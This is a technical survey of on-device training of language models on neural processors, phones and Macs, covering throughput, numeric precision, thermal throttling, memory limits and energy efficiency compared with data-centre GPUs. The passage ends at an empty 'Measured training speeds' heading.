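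On the M1 and M2, loss scaling can cause overflow well below the usual FP16 maximum. One way of slicing an array on these chips multiplies values by 16 internally, so anything above 4,094 becomes infinity. In a test built to provoke the problem, the weight gradients of a convolution were correct with a loss scale of 384, and the first infinity appeared at 512. The digit network never reached the limit, even at a scale of 65,536, because its large gradients didn't pass through that operation. Chips from the A15 generation on don't have the problem.

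On a very small model, the engine trained about as fast as the GPU's best result and faster than the CPU. ANEForge's *Training on the ANE*, the documentation for Bryngelson's open-source software, reports times for 2,340 training steps on a digit recogniser with about 200,000 weights. The engine took 0.93 seconds, which works out at about 0.26 trillion FLOP per second. The GPU took 0.87 seconds with Apple's MLX and 1.87 with PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, while the CPU took 1.40 with PyTorch. Each step on the engine took 0.4 milliseconds, and starting a program takes 0.23 milliseconds on an M1, so the test mostly measured overhead.

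Larger models would spread that overhead over more arithmetic, but ANEForge predicts that the GPU will pull ahead on large models that keep the processors busy. Compilation limits model size less than it first appeared to. Compiling a complete training step for an eight-layer model took about 162 seconds, but identical layers can share compiled programs. With sharing, a 16-layer model that predicts text one character at a time needed six programs, which compiled in about half a second.

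### Adapters on Qualcomm phones

The largest models in these experiments ran on phones. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (October 2026), Zheng, Cheng and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for models with 2 to 4 billion weights on two phones with 16 GB of memory. The OnePlus 13T has Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, and the newer OnePlus 15 has the 8 Elite Gen 5.

Because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, the NPU can load them once and keep them. Zheng and colleagues give it the arithmetic with these frozen matrices, and a standard PyTorch program on the CPU does everything else:

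1. At each layer, the CPU places the layer's inputs in shared memory, and the NPU multiplies them by the frozen matrix. The CPU works out the adapter's small contribution and adds it.
2. After the last layer, the CPU measures the error, counting only the tokens of the answer.
3. On the way back, layers whose activations did not fit in memory run forward again, with the NPU repeating the multiplications.
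4. The CPU sends the NPU the error signal for each matrix. While the NPU computes the input gradients, the CPU computes the gradients of the adapter.
5. After eight examples, the CPU updates the adapter and saves its progress, so that the job can stop and resume.

Most of the tests used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba. Its frozen matrices need 3.569 billion multiply-adds for one pass over a token. Training makes three such passes if every layer has to run forward again, for a total of 21.4 billion FLOP per token.

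#### Reading the weights backwards

Zheng and colleagues wanted the backward pass to use the copy of the weights already on the NPU. For FP16 weights, their software reads the matrix one strip at a time and transposes each strip in the chip's fast memory.

The 8-bit weights needed a different method. The NPU stores them in blocks of 32 that share a scaling factor and converts them to FP16 just before use. Quantising a transposed copy separately would group different weights together and round them differently, so the backward pass would compute gradients for a slightly different model. The chip's matrix unit takes one input arranged for activations and one for weights. Computing the transposed product, (dY·W)ᵀ = Wᵀ·dYᵀ, puts the weights on the activation side. The converted weights already have the right layout for that side, so the software has to rearrange only the gradients and results,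 which are much smaller. Tests confirmed that both passes used bit-identical weights.

#### Precision where the gradient needs it

Zheng and colleagues measured how far the adapter's gradients moved from an FP32 reference when they stored Qwen3.5-4B's frozen weights in different formats:

| Format of the frozen weights | Error in the adapter's gradients |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 7.7% |
| FP16 | 9.3% |
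| 8-bit | 18.8% |
| 8-bit, with the recurrent layers in FP16 | 9.6% |
| 4-bit | 98.0% |

Most of the 8-bit error came from the model's recurrent layers, which pass a running summary from each token to the next. An error in their weights gets into the summary and affects every later token. Keeping only these layers in FP16 removed nearly all of the extra error, and the weights took up 4.74 GB, compared with 7.14 GB for all FP16. Models without recurrent layers can use 8-bit weights everywhere.

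The 4-bit result is a reason to be cautious about memory estimates that assume 4-bit training. It doesn't rule such training out, since QLoRA, a common method on GPUs, trains adapters on top of 4-bit weights. The table measures how far the gradients are from those of the unquantised model, and a 4-bit model can still learn from its own gradients. But the simple 4-bit format that this NPU software uses for inference would be a poor choice for training this model.

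#### Scaling row by row

The rows of the error signal, one for each token, differed too much in size for a single loss scale to suit them all. The software multiplies each row by its own power of two, chosen to bring the row's largest value near 4,096, and divides the result by the same number afterwards. Scaling by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so it adds no rounding error.

A row can still overflow when the chip adds up its products. The software flags any partial result that reaches 60,000 and sends its row again at 1/256 of the scale, up to three times. This rarely happened. The software flagged no rows in the full runs on the Qwen3.5 models and had to repeat 52 in a full run on Qwen3-4B, an older model.

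### From 17 trillion to 1 trillion

On the newer phone, the routines that compute input gradients reached 13.0 trillion FLOP per second with FP16 weights and 17.0 trillion with 8-bit weights. Zheng and colleagues compared processors using forward multiplications of one size, which ran at about 5.3 trillion FLOP per second on the NPU and 0.78 trillion on the CPU.

Complete training runs on Qwen3.5-4B processed about 50 tokens per second. At 21.4 billion FLOP per token, this is 1.07 trillion FLOP per second, or 6–8% of the rate the gradient routines reached on their own. A third of the arithmetic in these runs repeats the forward pass to save memory, so the useful rate is about 0.7 trillion FLOP per second. If Jon Peddie Research's estimate of 100 TOPS for this chip is right, and FP16 runs at half the INT8 rate, even 1.07 trillion is only about 2% of the chip's FP16 peak.

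Most of the missing time goes to the CPU. Zheng and colleagues profiled one 744-token example on the newer phone, and it took about 13.5 seconds. Calls to the NPU, including time the CPU spent waiting for it, made up 15% of the CPU time. The recurrent layers' state updates, the adapters and other small operations made up 56%. An infinitely fast NPU would shorten such a step by only about 15%, so a phone with twice the TOPS and the same CPU would train hardly any faster with this software.

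Using the NPU still made training much faster. On the older phone, a step of 3,431 tokens took 251 seconds on the CPU alone, even after the researchers had optimised its code, and 62 seconds with the NPU added. The NPU method was also much faster than training on the phones' GPUs. On Llama 3.2 3B, QVAC Fabric, a GPU training program from the company Tether, processed 3.9 useful tokens per second on the older phone and 5.1 on the newer one, compared with 72.9 and 65.1 with the NPU. QVAC Fabric also crashed in every attempt on the older phone, so immature software may explain part of the gap.

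#### One night of training

The main test imitates a phone that learns from its owner overnight. It makes two passes over 882 examples, 1.48 million tokens in total, in 222 optimizer steps. The six complete runs took 7.8 to 9.0 hours each, all with an external cooler attached to the phone.

Without the cooler, the newer phone reached the level that Android classes as severe heat after about 18 minutes of constant load. Zheng and colleagues added a controller that pauses the job when the phone gets warm and resumes it when the phone has cooled. In a 3.2-hour run, the controller paused the job 81 times, and the phone trained for 64% of the time. The average speed was 27 tokens per second, or 0.58 trillion FLOP per second, about half the rate with the cooler. At that speed, the full overnight job would take more than 15 hours.

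Training used 0.23 joules per token above what the idle phone draws, a third of what the CPU alone needed. The phone drew 13.3 to 13.8 watts, which comes to about 94 watt-hours for the whole overnight job. The same test used roughly 5 watt-hours and drained 16% of the battery, so one night's training would take about three full charges, and the phone has to stay plugged in.

Neural processors are efficient as components. maderix's *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2* reports that the M4's engine reached 19 trillion FLOP per second at 2.8 watts, or 6.8 trillion FLOP per joule. Zheng and colleagues' phone achieved about 0.09 trillion FLOP per joule during training. These are different chips, and the phone's figure includes the CPU, the memory and a lit screen, but training on a phone means powering and cooling the whole device. An H100 at 40% utilisation and its full 700 watts does nearly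 0.6 trillion FLOP per joule, before counting the rest of the server. On this evidence, moving adapter training from data centres to phones would use more electricity for the same arithmetic.

#### The quality of the adapters

Training on the phones lost almost no quality. On LaMP-2, a benchmark in which a model picks tags for films to suit a particular user, adapters trained on the phones scored within 1.01 percentage points of adapters trained on a desktop GPU for all three models tested, and the largest gap was in the phone's favour. Llama 3.2 3B scored 32.2% without an adapter, 61.1% with the phone-trained adapter, and 61.1% and 61.3% with the two GPU-trained adapters.

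The overnight job's adapter answered 103 of 175 questions about the next day correctly, against 108 for one trained on a GPU, a difference small enough to be chance. On a larger set of 510 questions, the overnight adapter got 241 right and the GPU-trained one 243. All six overnight runs, on both phones, produced exactly the same adapter.

Zheng and colleagues also tried training without a backward pass, using an existing method called MeZO. It makes small random changes to the weights being trained, runs the model forward and estimates the gradient from the change in the error. Inference software can already do all of this. But MeZO's best result on any of the three models was 37.9%, while all three exceeded 57% after one pass through the data with real gradients.

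### Windows laptops

Microsoft recommends running models on an NPU through Windows ML, which identifies the hardware in a laptop and downloads the matching software from the chip's maker, such as Qualcomm's QNN or Intel's OpenVINO. Developers supply an already trained model, usually converted to a low-bit format, and Windows ML runs it. If the NPU's software fails, the work moves to the GPU or CPU. Microsoft's guidance doesn't cover computing gradients on the NPU.

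AMD's guides divide the work the same way. AMD (2025) shows how to adapt a small Llama model to reports from drilling sites. The developer fine-tunes the model and quantises it before putting it on the laptop's NPU and integrated GPU. A separate AMD tutorial on fine-tuning with PyTorch requires a Radeon GPU.

AMD, however, lets programmers control its NPU directly. They use tools called IRON and mlir-aie to decide what each of the chip's small processors does and how data moves between them. *IRONSmith* (2026), which presents a visual editor for this work, describes the existing method as requiring deep expertise.

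In *Unlocking the AMD Neural Processing Unit for ML Training on the Client*, Rösti and Franz (2025) used these tools to fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a Linux laptop. They ran the large matrix multiplications on the NPU and the rest of the training on the CPU, including the matrix transposes needed for the backward pass. Training was 1.7 times as fast as on the CPU alone when the laptop was plugged in and 1.2 times as fast on battery. It ran at hundreds of billions of FLOP per second, against a peak of about 4 trillion.

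AMD's chip has an advantage over Apple's and Qualcomm's because it multiplies BF16 numbers and adds the products in FP32. BF16 has a wide range, so gradients rarely vanish or overflow, and the software needs neither loss scaling nor row-by-row corrections.

Qualcomm's laptop and phone NPUs both belong to the Hexagon family, so Zheng and colleagues' method might also work on the laptop chips. Laptops also have more room for cooling. Intel's laptop NPUs have FP16 arithmetic, but Chips and Cheese had difficulty running even an image generator on one, which suggests that building a backward pass for them would take a lot of work.

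### Is the barrier software?

*ANE Training* concludes that "the barrier has always been software support, not hardware capability". The evidence supports this well as a claim about whether the chips can train at all. Training worked on hardware from three makers, none of which had built it for training, and the results on the Qualcomm phones were about as good as a GPU's.

Several apparent hardware limits turned out to be software quirks. Apple's compiler fixes the weights in a program only if the programmer supplies them as constants. The maderix project reported that the engine fails with an error when a program has several inputs, and avoided this by packing everything into one input. Kumaresan later got the same error code and found that several inputs work if they all occupy the same amount of memory. Kumaresan lists joining two arrays as an operation that the compiler rejects, but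 Bryngelson's software uses it, and its gradient has been checked.

Other limits are built into the chip. No driver update will give Apple's engine BF16 multipliers or raise the 4,094 limit on the M1 and M2. Loss scaling and row-by-row corrections work around narrow formats but add some complexity. The problem is much worse on NPUs that support only low-bit integers, as many do according to Microsoft. Training generally needs floating-point gradients, as *TrainDeeploy* (2026), a system for fine-tuning small transformers on very small devices, points out, so these chips could at best help with the forward pass.

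The claim is weakest on speed:

| Project | Chip | What it trained | Training rate, trillion FLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ANE Training* | Apple M4 | All weights, up to 596 million | 0.8–1.7 | 5–9% |
| Kumaresan | Apple M4 Max | All weights, 110 million | 0.41, including reloads | 2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, with cooler | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Adapters for 4 billion weights | 1.07 | about 2%, from an estimated rating |
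| Zheng and colleagues, without cooler | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Adapters for 4 billion weights | 0.58 | about 1%, from an estimated rating |
| Rösti and Franz | AMD laptop NPU | GPT-2 | below 1 | below 25% |

The projects count operations differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But complete training steps on Apple's and Qualcomm's chips run at roughly 1 trillion FLOP per second or less, although the chips' peak speeds are in the tens of trillions.

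Better software could probably raise these rates. Before using the NPU, Zheng and colleagues made CPU training 1.44 times as fast by combining small operations, and Bryngelson showed that an NPU can do much of the work the other projects leave to the CPU. The gains are limited on Qualcomm's chips because the recurrent layers keep their running state in FP32, while the NPU's matrix unit writes only FP16. Moving that work off the CPU would mean using the chip's less powerful vector unit. A faster step also won't help a phone that already has to pause to cool down, unless the step uses less energy.

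The software barrier is also harder to overcome on other people's devices than these experiments suggest. Each Apple project relies on private interfaces that an operating-system update can break, and Bryngelson warns that they are not safe to use in App Store apps. A programmer can accept these limitations on a personal Mac, but training on the neural processors of hundreds of millions of iPhones would in practice need Apple's support.

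## What memory, heat and battery leave over hours of training

A phone that can run one training step may be unable to run thousands in a row. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained LoRA adapters for SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on an iPhone 17 Pro. They followed each run until it finished or the battery died. Each adapter learned from one person's product reviews to predict the rating that person would give next. The five review histories held 405 to 987 reviews each, and training went through each history three times, one review per step. The longest run took more than seven hours.

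The training software, MLX, ran on matrix units inside the A19 Pro chip's GPU, which Apple confusingly calls Neural Accelerators. These are separate from the Neural Engine, which was not used. A total that counts only neural processors therefore includes the Neural Engine's 35 TOPS but omits the hardware that did the training.

The GPU and Neural Engine share cooling, as the parts of a laptop chip do, so adding their ratings together would not give the right total either. *ThermE* (2026) loaded the CPU and GPU of a small edge chip separately and together, and found that all the chip's temperature zones heated and cooled together. While running a language model for 150 minutes, the chip first lowered the GPU's clock speed after 22 minutes and the CPU's a minute and a half later. These tests did not include an NPU, but one on the same silicon would add to the heat.

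### Six of the twelve gigabytes

The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory, but iOS shuts down any app that uses too much of it. Apple doesn't publish the limit. Geyko and colleagues estimated it at about 6 GB by training with longer and longer texts until iOS shut down their app. The app had special permission to use extra memory. Without that permission, iOS stopped training at 750 tokens.

They stored the models' weights in 4 bits and measured peak memory in GB:

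| Model | Activations | 32 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | All kept | 2.3 | 4.7 | Killed | – |
| SmolLM3-3B | Recomputed | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | All kept | 5.7 | Killed at 64 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Recomputed | 4.7 | 5.6 | Killed | – |

The system is usable only if it recomputes activations, because 89% of the reviews, with their prompts, are longer than 512 tokens. Recomputing them lowered training speed by 15–23%. The 8-billion-weight model trains on the phone, but only on texts of up to 256 tokens, and just 0.3% of the examples are that short.

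The researchers also tried recomputing several layers at a time. If a model has L layers and the software recomputes them in groups of K, peak memory is:

M(K) = aL/K + bK + c

The first term covers the saved inputs, at 8.1 MB per group for 1,024 tokens. The second covers the activations inside the one group the backward pass is working on, at 282 MB per layer. The rest, including the weights, comes to 3.61 GB. SmolLM3-3B has 36 layers, so recomputing them one at a time takes 4.2 GB. Groups of six take 5.4 GB. Groups of nine would take 6.2 GB, and iOS killed the app at that size. Keeping the activations of all 36 layers would bring the total to about 14 GB, more than the phone has.

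Full training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 6 GB holds the training state of about 375 million weights, with no room left for activations. A phone working alone could therefore pretrain only a very small model.

### The backward pass nobody had used

Geyko and colleagues first noticed a software problem in the timings. With LoRA and recomputation, the backward pass does about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so it should take about twice as long, but it took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long on texts of 250 tokens or more.

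The delay came from the way MLX stores 4-bit weights, in groups of 64 that share a scaling factor. In the forward pass, the GPU adds up the products for a whole group and applies the scaling factor once at the end. In the backward pass, each weight in a sum comes from a different group, so the GPU can't apply one scaling factor to the total. A separate GPU routine, or kernel, can recover most of the saving by scaling the error signal once per group and reusing the result.

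This is the unused MLX routine mentioned earlier. It was written for the matrix units, but the backward pass ran on the GPU's slower general-purpose units. The routine gave wrong results because it looked up weights as if the matrix had the opposite layout, and because it read and wrote past the end of a matrix whose size didn't fit its tiles.

With the kernel repaired and in use, training a complete adapter on the 405-review history took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 and used a third less energy, and the model learned just as well. MLX has used the repaired kernel by default since version 0.32.3, and the speed and energy figures below include the improvement.

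Other software has the same gap. In August 2026, Geyko and colleagues read the source code of ten other programs for running or training models and found an accelerated kernel for this step in only one, ExecuTorch, whose developers had added it in July. Three more, including the popular llama.cpp, first convert the 4-bit weights back to higher-precision numbers. On the iPhone, a fast version of that approach made the backward pass 12–44% slower than the repaired kernel and used 1.1 to 1.5 GB more memory, a large share of a 6 GB limit. The remaining six, including Apple's Core ML and Google's LiteRT, have no backward pass for quantised weights.

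This is good evidence that immature software slows training on phones, though the repair has already delivered the easiest gain. The backward pass now takes 1.8 to 2.2 times as long as the forward pass, about what we would expect from the arithmetic involved. Multiplications with the frozen weights take up most of each step and the adapter only 7%, so a leaner adapter would save little time.

Putting adapters on only the last 24 of the 36 layers made training 34–45% faster, because the error signal can stop before it reaches the first 12. In a server test on tagging films, this reduced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

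### Half speed after half an hour

A cool phone started at 166 tokens per second. Half of the eventual slowdown came within about six minutes, and after 32 to 38 minutes the speed was within 5% of its final level. All five plugged-in runs settled at 83 to 89 tokens per second and stayed there for hours. Heat probably caused the slowdown, since iOS lowers the chip's clock speed to keep its temperature down.

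LoRA training takes about 4 FLOP per weight per token, or 12 billion FLOP per token for this model. The phone therefore starts at 2.0 trillion FLOP per second and sustains 1.0 to 1.1 trillion. Counting the repeated forward pass would raise the sustained rate to about 1.5 trillion, but a machine with more memory could skip that work. A one- or two-minute benchmark would overstate the phone's useful training speed by a factor of two.

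The Neural Engine is rated at 35 TOPS, which implies about 17.5 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. Using that rating in a total would put the phone at about 17 times the training speed its GPU can sustain. An H100 at 40% utilisation does 396 trillion FLOP per second, as much as nearly 400 of these phones training at once.

Phones also slow down when they run models without training them. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had several devices write the same essay 20 times with a 1.5-billion-weight model, pausing for one second between essays. An iPhone 16 Pro slowed by 41.5%, from 40.5 tokens per second to 23.7. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by only 15%, but the researchers had kept its screen off and chosen settings that avoided heat peaks. In earlier runs without those settings, Android had cut its GPU to a minimum speed.

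A 40-TOPS NPU from the company Hailo, attached to a Raspberry Pi computer, ran at an almost constant speed on less than 2 watts while generating 6.9 tokens per second. This is weak evidence that it could sustain training, because it was using only about 0.05% of its rated arithmetic capacity. A chip that generates one token at a time has to wait for weights to arrive from memory, while training processes hundreds of tokens at once and keeps the multipliers much busier.

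### Why resting the phone doesn't help

A hot phone recovers quickly. After an hour of continuous training, Geyko and colleagues stopped the job and ran a single step every two minutes. The phone regained half of its lost speed within four minutes and 95% within six. It seems natural to use this by resting the phone now and then, but every schedule they tried did less work per hour than training without a break:

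| Schedule | Work per hour, compared with continuous training |
|---|---|
| One-second pause after each step | 91–92% |
| Three-second pause after each step | 78–79% |
| Ten minutes of training, two of rest | 88–89% |

The three-second pause cooled the phone and cut the time for each step from 5.2 seconds to 3.6. But each cycle took 6.6 seconds with the pause included, so training was slower overall.

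This is probably because chips need a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. Power rises with the clock speed multiplied by the square of the voltage, so the last bit of speed takes a disproportionate amount of energy. Because the phone's case can shed only a limited number of watts, the chip does more arithmetic by running slowly all the time than by alternating between fast and idle.

Tests on an NPU show a similar pattern. *EnerInfer* (2026) ran a 1.5-billion-weight model repeatedly on a mobile device, starting with its case at 37 °C. At the default speed, the device produced 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching its temperature limit. With an energy-saving setting, it lasted 165 seconds and produced 1,784 tokens. That is 2.6 times as many tokens at about 60% of the speed, partly because the device had more time to lose heat. Moving the work from the GPU to a neural processor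 doesn't remove the temperature limit.

The Snapdragon phones might also have finished training sooner by running slowly and steadily instead of pausing. Android apps can get a forecast of how close the phone is to slowing down. An iPhone app can't choose a clock speed, and the only temperature information it gets is a four-level warning. In the recovery test, that warning took 26 minutes to return to normal, long after the phone had regained its speed.

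### 1.3 million tokens per charge

Training drew 4.0 to 4.2 watts on top of the 0.26 watts the phone uses when idle with its screen on. This works out to about 0.04 joules per token, whatever the length of the history. The battery provides about 52,000 joules for training before the phone shuts down, enough for 1.3 million tokens or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

Geyko and colleagues estimated battery use from complete training runs on battery power. Training the 405-review adapter used 47% of a charge. Training on a 550-review history used 80%, and two attempts that started at 85% ran out of power within 60 steps of the end. Training on the 987-review history emptied a full battery in 3.6 hours, with little more than half of the steps done. iOS reports the battery level only in increments of 5%, so the energy figures are approximate, but they agree closely from run to run.

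Power use also changes little with the software. The phone drew about 4.3 watts with the old kernel and 4.2 with the repaired one, so the repair saved energy by finishing the work sooner. Over long runs, the phone's speed in tokens per second is roughly the power its case can shed as heat divided by the energy each token takes.

Plugging the phone in removes the battery limit but makes training 5–10% slower, perhaps because charging also produces heat.

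### Training with the screen on

Overnight would be the obvious time to train on a phone, since it is usually charging and nobody needs the processor, but iOS restricts GPU use in the background. An ordinary app loses access to the GPU within seconds of leaving the screen. Apple has a permission for longer background jobs that use the GPU, but not every device supports it, and the iPhone 17 Pro in these tests reported that no GPU was available, so the training app had to stay open with the screen on for the whole run.

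iOS 27 may loosen this a little. In *App Intents in iOS 27*, Crosley describes a way for an app's task to run past the old 30-second background limit. Cassinelli writes in *App Intents are Limited to Thirty Seconds* that the feature offers GPU access "on supported devices", but doesn't specify whether those include iPhones.

Even a permitted job may not finish. According to Apple's documentation, the system can abruptly end a continued background task when resources run short, starting with tasks that show little or no progress. A training program can limit lost work by saving the adapter often, since it is only a few megabytes.

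Apps that use the Neural Engine in the background are still subject to Apple's control. In a 2025 talk for developers, Apple called energy the most fundamental constraint on background work and listed Neural Engine use among the things that consume it. One developer asked for a priority setting that would stop Apple's own AI features from interrupting an on-device model in the background. An Apple engineer replied, in Apple's *On Performance & Backgrounding*, that the system manages these requests according to conditions such as heat, and that apps cannot influence it.

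These limits are mostly policy choices, which Apple could change in a software update. It already lets iPhones index photos and back up data while they charge, and Geyko and colleagues suggest allowing training during charging too. Android is already less strict about background work.

### The same energy per FLOP as a data centre, or nearly

The iPhone is surprisingly energy-efficient. The 405-review run used 26,200 joules to process about 640,000 tokens. At 12 billion FLOP per token, it achieved 0.29 trillion FLOP per joule, or 0.28 trillion including the phone's idle power. The Snapdragon phones, which did much of the work on their CPUs, achieved about a fifth as much on the same basis.

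The H100's energy efficiency depends on how much of the data centre one includes. The earlier figure of nearly 0.6 trillion FLOP per joule, at 40% utilisation, is for the chip alone, but a server also has CPUs, memory and fans. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) found that a server with eight H100s drew 7.92 kilowatts, or 990 watts per H100, while fine-tuning a model built on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

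That is well under the server's rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, and seems typical. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these measurements with data from larger systems and found that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of rated power.

Cooling and power distribution add to the bill. The table assumes that they add 20% to what the server uses:

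| What is counted | Watts | Trillion FLOP/s | Trillion FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro, training only | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| iPhone 17 Pro, with idle power | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| H100 chip alone | 700 | 396 | 0.57 |
| H100 with its share of the server | 990 | 396 | 0.40 |
| H100 with server and cooling | 1,190 | 396 | 0.33 |

The phone's rate here is slightly higher than the 1.0 to 1.1 trillion above because the phone trained faster on battery power than when plugged in.

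The phone needs about twice as much energy as the bare H100 for the same arithmetic, but only about 20% more than the H100 with its server and cooling. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 34%, the H100 with its server and cooling would be no more efficient than the phone, and at 50% it would be about 1.5 times as efficient. Latif and colleagues report that their GPUs were 93% busy, but a busy GPU can still run far below its peak arithmetic rate, so this figure doesn't establish the utilisation.

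This comparison favours the phone because its figure leaves out the energy lost in charging the battery and everything needed to make many phones work together. The phone's chip is also newer, dating from 2025, while the H100 came out in 2022.

An H100 trains a little over 300 times as fast as the phone, but it also draws about 235 times as much power, counting its share of the server, so efficiency explains only a little of the gap. Phones are slow at training mainly because a thin, sealed case with no fan can get rid of only a few watts of heat.

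### Slower phones, and a laptop on battery

The iPhone 17 Pro is one of the best phones for this work, and experts had just fixed its software. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how training goes with less help. Its open-source program trains models on Android phones in plain C++ and doesn't yet use their accelerators.

On an iQOO phone, LoRA training of a model with 0.5 billion weights took 107 seconds per step of up to 1,024 tokens. That is at most 9.5 tokens per second, or about 0.02 trillion FLOP per second, a fiftieth of the iPhone's sustained rate. The phone's chip can train faster than this. The iQOO 15 in the study has the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, and training with that chip's NPU ran at least 20 times as fast, even without a cooler. Running PyTorch on the iQOO through a Linux emulator was slower still, at 489 seconds per step.

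An older mid-range phone, the Huawei nova 9 Pro, needed about 290 seconds for a step of the same size, which works out to 0.007 trillion FLOP per second. Its battery fell below 60% after about four hours, and the program then halved its speed to save the owner's battery. The two Huawei phones with 8 GB of memory could not train even GPT-2 with 124 million weights until the researchers turned on a memory-saving form of attention. A 270-million-weight model needed all of their memory-saving methods, including moving idle weights to storage.

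People can still use such slow training. In a three-month trial, 28 students' phones trained a personal health assistant at night on data from the students' smartwatches. An AI judge rated its answers above those of the untrained model in all five categories.

Geng and colleagues also report energy use, but their figures look too low. One 7.8-hour run supposedly took 22,300 joules, an average of only 0.8 watts. The program estimates power from a profile stored in Android rather than measuring it. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that such software estimates can be very inaccurate when a phone runs a language model for a long time and its clock speed keeps changing.

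Laptops have fans, so heat is less of a problem for them, but battery power limits them too. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' tests, a gaming laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics card ran the essay task at a steady 132 tokens per second, with no sign of slowing from heat. But on battery power the card drew only about 34 of its rated 75 watts, and nonstop use would have drained the laptop in two to three hours. The tests ran inference on a discrete card, which is much faster than a laptop's neural processor, so they are only a rough guide to training on an ordinary laptop. A plugged-in laptop could use the card's full power if its fans can keep up.

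## Macs with large unified memory

Most of the limits on training with phones are much weaker in a desktop Mac. A Mac Studio has fans, runs on mains power and can use its GPU all night. Its CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so in the largest version the GPU can use most of the 512 GB. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has only 32 GB.

Software is also less of an obstacle. Apple's MLX framework officially supports training on the GPU, and PyTorch runs on it too. These Macs also have a Neural Engine, but Kumaresan noted in March 2026 that no public framework trained language models on it. The experiments below all use the GPU, so the Neural Engine's rating can't be used to predict their results.

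### Which versions Apple still sells

The most useful versions were unavailable for part of 2026. Apple launched the M3 Ultra Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory, but iClarified (2026) reports that it withdrew this option as the memory shortage worsened. At one point, according to Tom's Hardware, buyers could get no more than 96 GB with the M3 Ultra and 64 GB with the M4 Max.

The 512 GB option returned on 28 October with the new M5 Ultra chip. Miller (2026) reports in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* that it costs $22,299, with delivery in late November to early December. The same machine with 96 GB costs $6,799, so the extra memory costs $15,500. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, this upgrade costs 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025.

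| Machine | Largest memory | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit matrix rate, TFLOP/s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 120–140, estimated | 480 W, rated maximum |
| Mac Studio or MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | about 70, estimated | GPU peaks near 80 W |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra (previous model) | 512 GB at launch | 819 GB/s | about 28, nominal FP32 rate | 270 W at full load |
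| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 990, peak | 700 W |

The M5 Ultra's memory, bandwidth and power figures come from Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications, and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) gives Apple's power figure for the M3 Ultra. Jason Snell, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Mac Studio 2026*, reports that Apple told journalists four linked Mac Studios can run from one standard wall outlet. At 480 watts each they would need 1,920 watts, more than an ordinary 15-amp American outlet can supply, so Apple presumably expects them to draw less.

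The MacBook Pro's cooling is more limited. Creative Strategies' *M5 Max* reports that the chip's CPU started at about 75 watts and settled near 50 as it warmed up, while the GPU reached about 80 watts only in short bursts. A laptop may therefore lose some speed during long training runs, though the tests did not include a run of that kind.

### The matrix units in newer GPUs

Macs with chips before the M5 multiply matrices on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. From the M5 on, each GPU core also has a dedicated matrix unit, as in the iPhone 17 Pro. *BaseRT* (Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann, 2026) explains that these units speed up reading a prompt but not writing an answer, because memory bandwidth limits that step. Training should also benefit, since it handles many tokens at once, as reading a prompt does.

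The M5 Ultra's matrix rate in the table is an estimate, but three ways of calculating it roughly agree:

- *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* measured 7.5 trillion FLOP per second on the five GPU cores of an A19 iPhone chip and estimates 70 trillion for a 40-core M5 Max. Doubling that for the 80-core M5 Ultra gives 140 trillion.
- Bergach (2026), in *Bandwidth, Not FLOPS*, measured up to 19.6 trillion on a 12-core M6. At the same rate per core, 80 cores would reach 131 trillion.
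- Apple (2026) advertises up to 4.3 times the peak AI computing power of the M3 Ultra. If the comparison starts from that chip's nominal 28.3 trillion, the result is 122 trillion.

These are peak rates. On larger matrices (4,096 on a side), the rate on Bergach's M6 fell to 11 trillion FLOP per second, perhaps because the data no longer fitted in the chip's cache. Well-written software can still reach high rates with these units on real models. Waschkowski and colleagues' program processed prompts with a 27-billion-weight model at 498 tokens per second on an M5 Pro, a smaller chip than the M5 Max. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, that is about 27 trillion FLOP per second.

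How much the units speed up training is less certain. Creative Strategies' *M5 Apple Silicon* compared MLX on one M5 chip with and without the units, and found that they made prompt processing three to four times as fast. For training, Apple's best case is CopyCat, a tool in the visual-effects program Nuke that trains small image models. It runs up to 3.3 times as fast on the M5 Ultra as on the M3 Ultra. The matrix units don't account for all of that gain, because the new GPU is also up to 1.8 times as fast at graphics.

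The units help only if the program trains in 16 bits. In FP32, Bergach measured 4.3 to 4.8 trillion FLOP per second with them, about the same as the ordinary units' 4.4 trillion. The largest recent training experiments on Macs mostly used FP32.

### Measured training speeds

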